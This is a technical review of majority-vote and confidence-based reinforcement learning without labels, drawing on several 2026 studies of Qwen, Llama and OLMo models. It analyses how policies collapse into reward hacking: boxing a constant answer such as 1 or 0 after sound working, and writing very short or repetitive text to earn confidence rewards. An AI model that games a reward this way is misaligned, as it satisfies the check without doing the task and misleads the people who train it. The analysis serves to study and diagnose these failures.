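This result is compatible with an experiment by He and colleagues in which accuracy fell to zero even though the rewards were fixed. They reused the rollouts from before training for every update, so the reward never applied to anything the changed policy wrote. Shafayat and colleagues freeze only the labels, so the policy keeps producing new rollouts, and one that ends in 1 on the restaurant bill immediately gets a reward of 0.

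The comparison also raises doubts about the main reason to update the labels, which is that a better policy should produce better votes and so better labels. In these experiments, updating the labels brought no clear benefit and made training less stable. Huang and colleagues had already obtained large gains from fixed labels in 2022. Updating might still help in a run that stays stable for longer, because the votes would have more time to improve and fixed labels would not reflect that improvement.

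### The easiest third of the problems

The third remedy is to train only on easy problems. Shafayat and colleagues drew 32 responses to every DAPO problem from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They ranked the problems once by the share of correct responses, which requires gold answers, and once by the share of responses that agree with the majority, which does not. They then trained separately on the easiest third from each ranking.

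Training did not collapse on either subset over three passes, and test accuracy reached about the same level as training with gold rewards on all of DAPO. This was higher than the peak of majority-vote training on the full set, with only a third of the problems. Selecting the problems requires 32 responses to each of 17,398 problems, or about 557,000 in total, as many as a full pass of training on DAPO would use.

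Three passes over a third of the problems take about as many steps as one pass over all of them, roughly 1,090. That is about twice as many steps as the model trained on the full set took to reach its peak, so the difference between the runs is real. But it is fewer than the roughly 1,500 steps the model completed on MATH-12k before it collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues did not observe a collapse on the easy problems, but they acknowledge that one could still happen with longer training.

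During training on the easy problems, the majority-vote reward came close to 1 very quickly and then settled at around 0.9. The KL divergence stayed slightly higher than in training with gold rewards and far lower than in majority-vote training on all of DAPO. The entropy did not surge, and the model kept writing reasonable responses.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the high reward explains the stability. When nearly all the rollouts for a prompt agree, their advantages are small or rare, so training changes the policy little and it may not reach the constant answer before the run ends. Switching to the constant answer would also raise the average reward by only 0.1, from 0.9 to 1.

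This can be only part of the explanation. If a share v of the rollouts for a prompt agrees with the majority, the variance of their rewards, which measures the overall size of the advantages, is v(1−v). This is 0.09 at 90% agreement and 0.24 at 40%, so the signal at 90% is a little over a third as large. The total signal is smaller if the average agreement of 0.9 comes from many unanimous prompts and a few divided ones. But the model kept improving over several passes, so it still had enough signal to learn something.

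The direction of the signal may also matter. Suppose 28 of 32 rollouts for an easy problem agree on the right answer and one ends in 1. That rollout has an advantage of 0 − 28/31, or −0.90, so the update makes the answer 1 less probable. On a hard problem, the answers may be so scattered that 1 wins with four votes. Each of those four rollouts then has an advantage of 1 − 3/31, or +0.90, so the update makes 1 more probable. If these updates carry over between problems, a training set with few hard problems would make the model less likely to settle on a constant answer, even when the set provides plenty of signal.

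These two explanations imply different outcomes for longer training. If the easy problems provide little signal, the policy should drift slowly and collapse later. If they discourage the constant answer, training could remain stable for as long as the majorities on most problems hold. The published runs are too short to tell these cases apart.

The remedy also worked for Qwen3-14B-Base when trained on the problems that were easiest for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so one model's ranking can be useful for another. This was a fairly easy test, though, because problems that are easy for the smaller model are likely to be even easier for a stronger one with twice as many parameters.

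### Whether hard problems speed up collapse

Shafayat and colleagues chose easy problems because they hypothesized that collapse comes sooner when the training data are harder. They reason that on difficult problems, a model can more easily abandon what it learned in pretraining and maximize agreement than learn to solve the problems. The reward structure partly supports this. If the majority answer to a hard problem has 20% of the votes, always giving the same answer can raise the reward on that problem by 0.8, while learning the correct solution may take many more updates.

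Two comparisons support the hypothesis. The model collapsed sooner on DAPO than on MATH-12k, which is easier, and it did not collapse on the easiest third of DAPO within the same amount of training. However, difficulty is not the only difference in either comparison.

DAPO is also larger than MATH-12k, so the model saw only new problems before its peak on DAPO, whereas it had seen every MATH-12k problem twice before the reported collapse. The model went through the easy third of DAPO three times. The conjecture by Shafayat and colleagues about a steady supply of new prompts could explain part of the difference between the full and the easy set. They also use it to explain why accuracy held up when they trained on only 30 AIME problems.

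The 919 older AIME problems might have helped to separate the two factors, since they are difficult and few. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not collapse on them, but the run was too short to count against difficulty as the sole cause. It ended after about 575 steps, when the run on DAPO was only reaching its peak. The results for Qwen3-14B-Base on the same problems were mixed.

A more direct test would vary the difficulty of the problems while keeping the number of problems and passes the same. One could train for three passes on a random third of DAPO, and separately on the hardest third, then compare both runs with the one on the easiest third. If training on the random third also remained stable, repetition would be the likely explanation. If it collapsed, and training on the hardest third collapsed sooner, that would be good evidence that difficulty matters. Shafayat and colleagues report neither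 run, so their results support selecting easy problems as a practical precaution more firmly than they support the explanation for why it works.

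## Science problems: correct working followed by a final answer of 0

In a run on science problems, a model kept writing out its working and changed only the last line, unlike the model that answered 1 to every competition problem, which had also stopped writing mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes two of the science model's responses. Both reach the correct result but give 0 as the boxed final answer, and both receive the full majority-vote reward.

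### The training run

Rahman and colleagues studied when reinforcement learning still works with few problems, wrong labels or no labels. They trained models from two open families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, on mathematics, science questions (physics, chemistry and biology) and two computer-generated algorithmic puzzles that they call graph tasks. The majority vote was one of the two rewards they used that need no labels.

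They trained with GRPO, using 64 prompts per step, a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. For each prompt, they used 16 responses for the vote and the first eight of those for the update. Before training, they sampled 16 responses to each candidate problem and kept only problems that the model solved at least once and at most 15 times. They then drew problems as evenly as possible from these 15 difficulty levels. This selection requires gold answers, which the vote does not need.

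Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model with three billion parameters, was trained on 1,024 science problems. It improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Each pass through the problems takes 16 steps, so the model had by then seen each problem about 31 times. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a steady supply of new prompts pushes a policy towards a constant answer. New prompts may contribute to this, but this model reached a constant answer without them.

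The run also conflicts with the assumption that every prompt keeps its initial majority answer. If the 15 levels were equally common, the untrained model answered correctly more than half the time on nearly half of the problems. A policy that answers 0 to every problem must have lost most of those correct answers.

The paper is inconsistent about some details of the run. It gives the length of every experiment as 496 updates, but the printed responses come from step 846. Its appendix describes a sharp rise in reward followed by a decline for Qwen2.5-1.5B on science, while the main text names the 3B model. The two passages may describe different runs, or the same run with the model named differently.

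### Two problems that end in 0

The first problem asks for a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348, made with 100 g of water. The water is about 5.56 moles, so 0.2 moles of sucrose would make up 3.48% of the total moles. The response correctly multiplies 0.2 moles by 342 g per mole to get 68.4 g, but then gives \boxed{0} as its final answer.

In the second problem, a constant torque τ0 drives a wheel against a frictional torque of −kω, which grows with the wheel's speed. The wheel stops accelerating when the two torques balance, so its maximum speed is τ0/k. The response derives this too, but then gives 0 as its boxed answer.

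All the rollouts for each problem agreed on 0, so these two received a reward of 1. Rahman and colleagues do not explain why the shared answer was 0. An answer of 0 may have an advantage because there are few ways to write it. A mass, by contrast, can appear with or without its unit or with different rounding, and a formula can take several forms. If the program treats some of these as different answers, they split the vote.

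### Why the working can stay sound

The vote-counting program uses only the boxed answer, but the update applies a rollout's advantage to every token, including the working. One might therefore expect the working to change as much as the answer.

Suppose eight rollouts for the sucrose problem contain the same working, but six end in 0 and two in 68.4. The average reward is 6/8, so the six have an advantage of +0.25 each and the two have −0.75 each. For the shared working, the positive advantages total 1.5 and the negative ones −1.5, so they cancel. They do not cancel for the final answer, because 0 receives only positive advantages and 68.4 only negative ones. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, rescales the advantages, but those for the working still cancel.

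Real rollouts differ in their working, but the same reasoning holds on average. If the working does not affect the final answer, the majority-vote reward does not consistently push the working in any direction, and the KL penalty favours leaving it unchanged. A policy can therefore learn to box 0 while most of its output stays close to the starting model's.

The vote does not keep the working coherent, however. In the run by Shafayat and colleagues, essentially random tokens came before the boxed 1, although the KL coefficient was also 0.001. Rahman and colleagues include the KL penalty in the training objective, so it acts directly on the policy's token probabilities, while Shafayat and colleagues subtract it from the reward, where it affects training only through differences between rollouts. The two runs also differ in model, problems, batch size and algorithm, so it is unclear which difference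 mattered. The science model might also have become incoherent with more training.

Correct working makes the failure harder to notice during a training run. Someone skimming the responses sees competent chemistry and physics, and a check for garbled text or a sudden drop in length could miss the problem. Counting final answers across prompts still reveals the repeated 0.

One can also check, without gold answers, whether the working supports the answer. Rahman and colleagues call this property reasoning faithfulness and use OpenAI's o3 model to grade it. They instruct o3 to give the lowest grade when the final answer contradicts earlier steps, so both printed responses would receive that grade.

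Measured accuracy may also exaggerate how much ability the model has lost. The usual tests grade only the boxed answer, so a response that derives 68.4 g and then boxes 0 gets the same score as nonsense. Two chosen examples don't show how often the working was still correct. Researchers could find out by removing the last line from many responses and having the starting model complete them.

### Which models gained from the vote

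According to Rahman and colleagues, training on the majority vote helped only models specialised in mathematics. The table lists their majority-vote results alongside the saturation step from separate runs, in which they trained on eight problems with gold rewards. The saturation step is the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum.

| Model | Problems | Saturation step with gold rewards | Result with the majority vote |
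|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | Improved and remained stable |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | Improved |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | Reward jumped, then accuracy fell |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Not given | Improved, then collapsed after 500 steps |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph | 150 | Not given |
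| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph | 29 | Not given |

All the successes in the table come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-1.5B but had additional pretraining on about a trillion tokens of mathematical text, so the difference between the two on science is reasonable evidence that pretraining matters. It doesn't show that the protection lasts, since the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is also specialised in mathematics, ended up answering 1 to everything on DAPO.

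The paper gives no majority-vote result for the graph tasks. The nearest evidence is from runs with deliberately wrong labels, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse on these tasks once half of the labels were wrong. But Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, so specialisation in mathematics may help less on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

The experiments with wrong labels also help explain why the vote fails. To corrupt a label, Rahman and colleagues sampled 96 responses to the problem and took the most common incorrect answer. A wrong majority would choose the same answer, but these labels stay fixed during training. If Qwen models can learn from labels that are 70% wrong, a high error rate is probably not enough to cause collapse. With majority voting, the labels can also shift to 0 as the policy does. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with wrong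 labels used 2,048 problems and may have ended before step 500, when the vote failed.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the differences between models to faithfulness, meaning whether a response's working supports its answer. With gold rewards on eight mathematics problems, Llama reached the maximum reward quickly but often gave correct answers that its working did not support. They infer that it memorised the answers, and argue that such models also fail with weaker rewards. This explanation fits Llama on mathematics better than it fits the collapse on science, where the share of correct responses with supporting working was high for all the models. To tell the models apart on science, they had to measure how varied the faithful responses were.

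### Preparing Llama before training on the vote

If weak pretraining and unfaithful reasoning cause the failure, fixing them beforehand should help. Rahman and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, using mathematics, where it had failed most clearly. They changed two things before reinforcement learning began:

- **Continued pretraining.** One version of the base model trained on about 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text. The other skipped this stage.
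- **Fine-tuning.** Each version then learned to reproduce solutions to the same 43,500 problems. In one variant, the solutions included long explicit reasoning, and in the other they did not.

All four models and Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama were then trained on the majority vote. Responses could now be up to 8,192 tokens long, to leave room for the reasoning.

The instruction-tuned model stayed level or got worse on every test. Fine-tuning without explicit reasoning brought no substantial gain, even after the extra pretraining. Fine-tuning with explicit reasoning improved the base model modestly and the model with the extra pretraining most. This held on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AMC, and on a set of hard science questions. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no numbers for the gains.

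The amount of computation does not explain the result. Explicit reasoning increased the fine-tuning data from 0.27 billion tokens to roughly 1 billion, but both amounts are tiny compared with the 52 billion tokens of pretraining, which were not enough on their own.

However, the remedy requires problems with known answers. Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer, so the model had 43,500 checked examples before it trained without labels.

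It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. A constant answer still gets full reward under the vote, and the Llama runs, at their stated length of 496 updates, would have ended before the point where Qwen2.5-3B collapsed. The experiment shows that preparation lets Llama gain from the vote, but not that it prevents a later collapse.

### Voting on programs

Majority voting is hard to apply to computer programs because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so comparing their text would find almost no agreement. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left it out of their experiments in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* for this reason, and their paper prints no degenerate responses. They instead rewarded a model's confidence in its own text, and in their main runs responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps. Because this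 collapse occurred under a different reward, it provides little evidence about whether majority voting on code would produce a constant answer.

*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) makes a vote possible by running each program on the same test inputs and comparing the outputs. One version of the reward goes to every program whose outputs match those of the program that agrees most with the others. A second version sets the target to the most common output for each input separately, so the target may combine the behaviour of several programs.

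Launer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. With 128 rollouts per prompt, the first version raised average accuracy (avg@64) from 30.8% to 36.9%. But the share of problems with at least one correct program among 64 fell from 48.9% to 45.0%, and choosing a program by vote became no more accurate. On held-out problems, the better of the two versions raised accuracy from 31.6% to 34.5%, a small gain given standard errors of about three points. Launer and colleagues blame wrong programs that agree with one another, since the "Lucky Hit" effect depends on wrong answers differing from each other.

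In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs that agree with the majority are wrong. Their model writes the test inputs itself, and a program's score is the share of inputs on which it gives a majority output. Programs that agreed with the majority on every input still failed the benchmark's hidden tests 44% of the time with Qwen3-4B and 52% of the time with Qwen3-8B. Programs that agreed on at most half of the inputs failed more than 91% of the time with either model, so disagreement is much better evidence of a mistake than agreement is of correctness.

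Training Qwen3-4B directly on this score raised its accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 26.0% to 27.8%, but lowered the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts from 34.4% to 30.9%. Xu and colleagues then updated only on the lower-scoring half of each group, which mostly makes unpopular programs less likely, and added a penalty for output that was too unpredictable. With both changes, accuracy rose to 36.7% and the share solved within 16 attempts rose to 46.3%.

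All these versions still allow a constant answer. Programs that always print 0 agree on every test, even if they first compute the right result, as the science model did. Launer and colleagues report no such collapse, but they stopped training once validation performance levelled off.

The method of Xu and colleagues would not reverse such a collapse either. If all but one of the programs in a group always print 0, and the remaining program is correct but never prints 0 on the test inputs, the correct program gets the lowest score and the update makes it less likely. The penalty on unpredictable output does not help, because a policy that always writes the same program is highly predictable.

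## How soon collapse arrives in different models and settings

The collapses on competition mathematics and science came after several hundred steps, but each figure comes from one model with one group of settings. He and colleagues mostly used one problem set and varied the settings, the model and the reward. Their majority-vote runs collapsed at points ranging from the first 20 steps to around step 1,000, and a few did not collapse during the observed period.

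### The reference run

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model, on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. Shafayat and colleagues' model came to answer 1 to every problem on the same set. He and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty, sampled at temperature 1, and allowed responses of up to 7,168 tokens. Each step used 64 problems with eight responses per problem, so one pass through the set took about 272 steps.

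Early in training, majority-vote rewards worked as well as gold rewards or slightly better on three sets of competition problems. Accuracy later declined, but only mildly compared with the earlier cases. Near the end of the first pass, the average vote reward was still below 0.6, whereas a policy that gave one answer to everything would have a vote reward of 1. Reward accuracy (the share of rollouts whose vote reward equals their gold reward) was still above 40%.

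He and colleagues print no responses from their collapsed policies, so the paper doesn't show whether any of them settled on a constant answer. In their plots, token entropy stayed below about 1.5 in the reference run, but it reached about 8 in some runs at other temperatures and about 5 in some runs with smaller mini-batches. Text that unpredictable is unlikely to be mathematics, and seems more like the random tokens in the competition run than the sound working in the science run.

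### Settings that hasten or delay collapse

Starting from the reference run, He and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect on collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6, 0.8, **1.0**, 1.2 | Earlier at 0.6 and 0.8, later at 1.2 |
| Prompts per update (mini-batch) | 1, 8, 16, 32, **64** | Within 20 steps at 1, latest at 64 |
| KL coefficient | **0**, 0.005 | About 40 steps later with the penalty |
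| Rollouts per prompt | 4, **8**, 16, 32 | Within 180 steps at 32 and 220 at 16, none in the first pass at 4 or 8 |

Bold type marks the reference values.

Mini-batch size had the largest effect on how soon collapse arrived. In the reference run, all 64 prompts of a step go into one update. With a mini-batch of one, each step makes 64 updates, all from rollouts generated before the first. He and colleagues blame the delay between generating the rollouts and training on them, because the later updates use votes from an older version of the policy.

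But the smaller mini-batch also increased the number of updates. Twenty steps with a mini-batch of one contain 20 × 64 = 1,280 updates, over four times as many as the reference run makes in a whole pass. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale updates, so one prompt can move the parameters about as far as 64 prompts would. The policy may have collapsed early because it moved further in each step. Training on one prompt at a time with fresh rollouts for every update would separate the two explanations.

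Collapse came sooner with more rollouts per prompt, even though more rollouts make the vote more reliable. He and colleagues say that a larger group strengthens the majority, citing their formula in which the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β), but that factor does not depend on group size. A more likely reason is that a vote among eight rollouts is partly random, so the model's most probable answer often loses when its lead is small. Updates from similar prompts then push in different directions and partly cancel. With 32 rollouts, the leading answer wins more regularly, so more of the updates push in the same direction.

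The same explanation would fit the effect of temperature, because at 0.6 or 0.8 the model's most likely answers take a larger share of the rollouts and win more of the votes. He and colleagues attribute the effect to a lower effective KL coefficient, but that explanation is hard to apply to runs that had no KL penalty. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered peak accuracy.

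He and colleagues then combined everything that had helped and trained for longer. The model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that tuning changes when collapse happens but doesn't prevent it, and that the limit may be fundamental. The evidence is good for Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on all of DAPO, but it doesn't extend to very small training sets, on which the same model stayed stable for 600 steps.

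A run can also look stable because it is short. When He and colleagues trained for one pass on each of four problem sets, accuracy clearly declined with the two largest sets (about 40,000 and 56,000 problems) but held steady or rose with DAPO and a set of 8,000. At 64 prompts per step, a pass takes 125 steps on the smallest set and 875 on the largest, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of training length than about the effect of the problems.

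### Differences between models

With the same settings, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 on DAPO. Three models derived from it collapsed later. The one with extra pretraining on mathematics was the first of these to collapse, followed by the one fine-tuned on example responses, and then Meta's own instruction-tuned version.

He and colleagues found a sharper contrast among Qwen-family models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to near zero by step 200, and its instruction-tuned version did little better. The vote reward of both models reached 1 by step 180. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had trained to reproduce long worked solutions from its much larger R1 model, kept its reward accuracy above 80% for the whole run of about 260 steps.

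This agrees with the finding by Rahman and colleagues that fine-tuning on explicit reasoning prepares a model for training on the vote. But the comparison is flawed because DeepSeek built the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on far more mathematics than Qwen2.5-1.5B. In addition, 260 steps is less than one pass through the data, and the undistilled Qwen3-1.7B-Base also went that long without collapsing.

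He et al. found that in both model families, the base model started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned one but collapsed sooner. This is evidence against a rival explanation they tested, that a policy collapses because it loses the unpredictability (entropy) it needs for reasoning. Under that explanation, models that start with higher entropy should last longer.

### Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose using the time of collapse to judge how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with gold rewards. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%.

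The 1% threshold is hard to reach because scattered wrong answers keep reward accuracy high, through the "Lucky Hit" effect. Reward accuracy can fall below 1% only if nearly every rollout either belongs to a wrong majority or gives a right answer that was outvoted. In a batch of 512 rollouts, a single prompt with all eight rollouts correct adds 1.6%, enough to keep reward accuracy above the threshold.

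The table gives the results for seven models, including OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. The ordinary runs used the reference settings. The fast runs used 32 prompts per step, eight rollouts and a mini-batch of one to make collapse happen sooner. The last two columns give results on AIME 2024. The first shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from one pass of training with gold rewards. The second shows the untrained model's pass@k gap, which is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts minus its accuracy on a single attempt.

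| Model | Collapse step, ordinary | Collapse step, fast | Gain with gold rewards | Pass@k gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 22 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 14 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 19 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 112 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 128 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 172 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 195 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

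He et al. list the seven fast values without naming the models, so the table matches them to models in the order the charts use. The ordinary values follow the order of a chart legend.

Five of the seven models crossed the threshold before step 272, while every problem was still new to them. A model that is almost unanimous and almost always wrong on new problems must have learned some behavior that carries over from one problem to the next. That behavior could be giving the same answer to every problem, or boxing a number copied from the question.

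In the ordinary runs, the models that collapsed later also gained more from gold rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.99 (1 would mean identical order). The pattern also holds among the five Qwen models alone, so it is not just a difference between families. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the gains of 6.67 and 7.08 points differ by only four responses out of 960. The pass@k gap, which requires no training, has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gains.

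Collapse steps from the fast runs predict the gains less well, with a rank correlation of 0.86, about the same as for the pass@k gap. Most of the drop in correlation comes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which collapsed at step 19, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until step 112. Someone choosing between the two by collapse step would have rejected Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although both gained 3.96 points.

The reduction in computation depends on these less reliable runs. He and colleagues estimate that the fast runs, which take 662 steps in total to collapse, use 1.19 billion tokens (7,000 tokens × 8 rollouts × 662 steps × 32 prompts). By the same method, training all seven models with gold rewards would take 6.66 billion tokens. The ordinary runs take 1,363 steps in total to collapse and, with 64 prompts per step, would use about 4.9 billion tokens, only about a quarter less than training with gold rewards.

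Measuring the collapse step as He and colleagues define it requires gold answers, because reward accuracy compares the vote reward with the gold reward. They also list not needing gold answers among the measure's advantages, but this is true only of the training. Waiting for the vote reward to approach 1 might serve as a substitute.

Several of the results are hard to reconcile:

- **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.** Its ordinary collapse step is 160, yet in the comparison of Qwen models its vote reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for the whole pass. Rahman and colleagues also found this model stable.
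- **Qwen3-1.7B-Base.** With a mini-batch of one it collapsed within 20 steps in the tuning experiments, but its fast collapse step is 172. Halving the number of prompts per step would explain a factor of about two, not eight or more.
- **Model size.** He and colleagues report that smaller models last longer, because Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted the 4-billion-parameter version. In the table, the larger model lasts longer in both the Qwen2.5 and the Qwen3 pair.

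The first two could result from matching values to the wrong models, or from differences between runs that the paper does not describe. The step at which each model collapses is therefore less certain than the overall contrast between most Qwen models and the Llama and OLMo models.

### Steps, prompts and passes

One study uses 16 prompts per step and another uses 64, so their step counts must be converted before they can be compared. Multiplying steps by prompts per step gives the number of prompts seen, and dividing that by the size of the training set gives the number of passes through the data.

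| Run | Event | Prompts seen | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Shafayat and colleagues | Accuracy peaks at steps 400–600 | 400–600 × 16 = 6,400–9,600 | ÷ 17,398 = 0.37–0.55 |
| Same run | Printed responses box 1 at step 1,200 | 1,200 × 16 = 19,200 | ÷ 17,398 = 1.1 |
| Science, Rahman and colleagues | Collapse after step 500 | 500 × 64 = 32,000 | ÷ 1,024 = 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues | Failure by step 40 | 40 × 64 = 2,560 | ÷ 17,398 = 0.15 |
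| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reference settings | Reward accuracy below 1% at step 280 | 280 × 64 = 17,920 | ÷ 17,398 = 1.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | Collapse at about step 1,000 | 1,000 × 64 = 64,000 | ÷ 17,398 = 3.7 |

The last row assumes 64 prompts per step, which fits the "roughly 4 epochs" that He and colleagues report.

The science model collapsed after about as many training steps as the competition model took to reach its peak accuracy. By then the science model had seen three to five times as many prompts and had gone through its much smaller training set about 31 times, while the competition model was only about halfway through its first pass. The prompt counts in the table also mark different stages of collapse. Accuracy peaks well before nearly all rewards are wrong, so the competition model's 6,400 to 9,600 prompts mark the start of its decline, while the 17,920 for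 Qwen3-1.7B-Base mark the end of that model's decline.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per prompt, after up to 180 × 64 × 32 = 368,640 rollouts. With eight rollouts per prompt, it reached step 280 after 280 × 64 × 8 = 143,360 rollouts. With larger groups, the model therefore collapses in fewer steps, but it may write more than twice as many responses first. Generating responses takes much of the computation, so a budget fixed in rollouts could favour larger groups, even though they look worse in the plots.

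No unit of training length gives a safe limit that carries over from one run to another. Among the runs in the table that used the same problems and 64 prompts per step, collapse came after anywhere from 2,560 to 64,000 prompts.

### Rewards based on confidence

A reward can measure how confident the model is in the text it writes, instead of comparing final answers. He et al. compared majority voting with four such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO, after tuning the settings for each.

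| Reward | What earns a high reward | Result within one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |

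The formulas explain the last three results. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token lowers it. A 20-token response has a probability of 0.12 if each token has a probability of 0.9. A 1,000-token solution has a probability of 0.00004, even if each token has a probability of 0.99.

Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage of short responses but gives one to responses padded with repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next repetition almost perfectly. Suppose 500 tokens of reasoning have an average log-probability of −0.3. Adding 1,500 repeated tokens at −0.01 raises the average to about −0.08, although the reasoning is no better.

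According to He and colleagues, the decline is slower with the majority vote partly because it doesn't directly reward brevity or repetition. The text can still degenerate, as it did in the competition run.

The two studies report different results for self-certainty. He and colleagues found it the most stable of the confidence rewards, and changing the mini-batch size or the number of rollouts had little effect on it, but it also improved the model little. Rahman and colleagues found that it led to collapse in every setting they tried. Run length may explain part of the difference, since one pass through DAPO takes about 272 steps, while their science run with the majority vote went past step 500.

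## Training on a few test problems: why results differ

Each collapse described so far happened on a training set of at least 1,024 problems. On sets of a few dozen problems, majority-vote training has often, but not always, stayed stable. Most of this evidence comes from test-time training, in which a model trains on the test problems before researchers measure its accuracy on them. This would be cheating if the training used the gold answers, but majority voting uses only the questions.

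### Gains on the test problems

Zuo and colleagues call their version Test-Time Reinforcement Learning. For each problem, they sample 64 responses for the vote and train on 32 of them with GRPO. They make more passes over smaller tests, with 10 over MATH-500, 30 over a set of AMC problems and 80 over the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one test also raised scores on the others. On MATH-500, accuracy rose almost as fast as it did when the model trained on the test's gold answers.

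Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per response before | Tokens per response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

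They conclude that the model lacks the knowledge to learn much from the hardest problems. But before training, the model did hardly better on level 1, the easiest, than on the hardest level, and it wrote longer responses to the level 1 problems, so difficulty can't explain its low scores. It probably rambled on many easy problems until it hit the 3,072-token limit without boxing an answer, and much of the gain at level 1 may come from learning to stop sooner.

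The convergence theorem of He and colleagues assumes that every problem keeps its initial majority answer. If so, training would raise accuracy to that of the first vote and no further. Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly fits this pattern on AIME 2024, where about 37% of the first pseudo-labels were right and accuracy ended at 40.2%, a difference of one problem. But on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the untrained model's vote over 16 samples, so many majority answers must have changed from wrong to right. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to updating the labels, since a better policy produces better votes. The vote would also improve if the model finished more of its responses.

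According to Zuo and colleagues, the method fails when the settings are unsuitable or the problems are too hard for the model. Entropy stayed high throughout two failed runs on AIME 2024 that used a poorly chosen temperature or batch size. They recommend a temperature of 1.0 rather than 0.6 for difficult tests, and more passes over small ones. They don't report what the failed models answered. The high entropy may mean that those models never settled on any answer, but the model that collapsed on DAPO also had high entropy.

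### One answer for each problem

Scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, offer a way to tell whether a model always gives the same answer to a given problem. Such a model gets either all or none of its samples right on each problem, so its score must be a multiple of 1/30, or 3.3%. Before training, none of the twelve models in the main results of Zuo and colleagues had such a score. Afterwards seven did, with scores from 0 to 46.7%. With the usual 16 samples per problem, only about one possible score in sixteen is a multiple of 1/30. The model at 46.7% was apparently right on 14 problems every time, so it had not settled on a single answer for all problems.

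Shafayat and colleagues saw the same thing directly when they ran Self-Rewarded Training on AIME 2024. The majority-vote reward nearly reached its maximum, and the model gave a single response to nearly every problem, yet accuracy remained high. They say this is the behaviour they had identified as optimal for the vote. Unlike in the DAPO run, the model must have given different answers to different problems, because accuracy was high and few of the 30 problems share an answer.

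Majority-vote accuracy rose only slightly above the untrained model's, and the gain was larger on larger test sets. One would expect a small gain if most problems kept their initial majority answer.

### How many problems it takes

The AIME runs may have been stable because they used so few problems, or because of the problems themselves. To separate these two explanations, He and colleagues drew random subsets of DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step.

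| Problems | Passes in 600 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

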